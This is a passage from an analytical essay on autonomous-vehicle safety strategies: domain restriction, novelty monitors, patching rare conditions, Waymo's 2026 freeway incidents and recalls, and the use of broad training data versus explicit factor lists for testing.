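Narrowing the domain is the fastest option, as Waymo's same-day restrictions show. Engineers don't need to understand the fault first, so it is the best immediate response to a serious accident. However, passengers lose service while the restriction lasts, which was about five months in San Antonio. The restriction also has to depend on something the company can measure in time, and the weather alerts in Atlanta did not meet this condition.

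A novelty monitor compares each new observation with the training data and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. It might have detected the stubble smoke, but it would not help with the ambulance, which looks ordinary to the system. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reject anomaly detection for blind spots partly because blind spots need not be rare. In San Antonio the car had already detected the dangerous water, so a novelty alarm would have added little unless it also made the car stop.

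Patching is unavoidable because some conditions will be discovered only on the road. How well it works depends on how the unseen conditions are distributed. Three patches remove the problem if three kinds of condition account for the whole 0.12%, but if 1,000 equally likely kinds account for it, 12 patches reduce it only to about 0.119%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a heavy tail of rare triggering events, finding enough unknown hazards to be confident in the system may cost more than any company can afford. A large fleet encounters rare conditions sooner, which speeds up patching, but every first encounter puts people at risk.

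Waymo's freeway problems suggest that a whole class of conditions is hard to patch. In July 2026, SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported that the cars were returning to freeways after an update for construction zones, with better scene recognition and routing. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred them from the state's freeways over continuing incidents, some in construction zones, according to CBS News. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. These reports don't establish whether the update failed or the later incidents had different causes. Either way, a patch should come with tests that vary the condition that caused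 the accident, such as the arrangement of cones, barriers and closed lanes, as well as a replay of the accident.

Any list of factors will be incomplete, whereas a network trained on broader data can learn from factors that nobody has named. Mallak and Maalouf's simulations provide some evidence for this, since features from a large pretrained model improved driving in unfamiliar conditions more than any choice of recordings did. But broad data can still lack a rare case or contain the wrong response to it, and more driving won't teach a system to distinguish an ambulance if its sensors can't. A company can train without a list, but it still needs one for testing, because testers would otherwise have no stated behaviour to check. That list needs a response for each output and a range that extends to the point where the car must stop.
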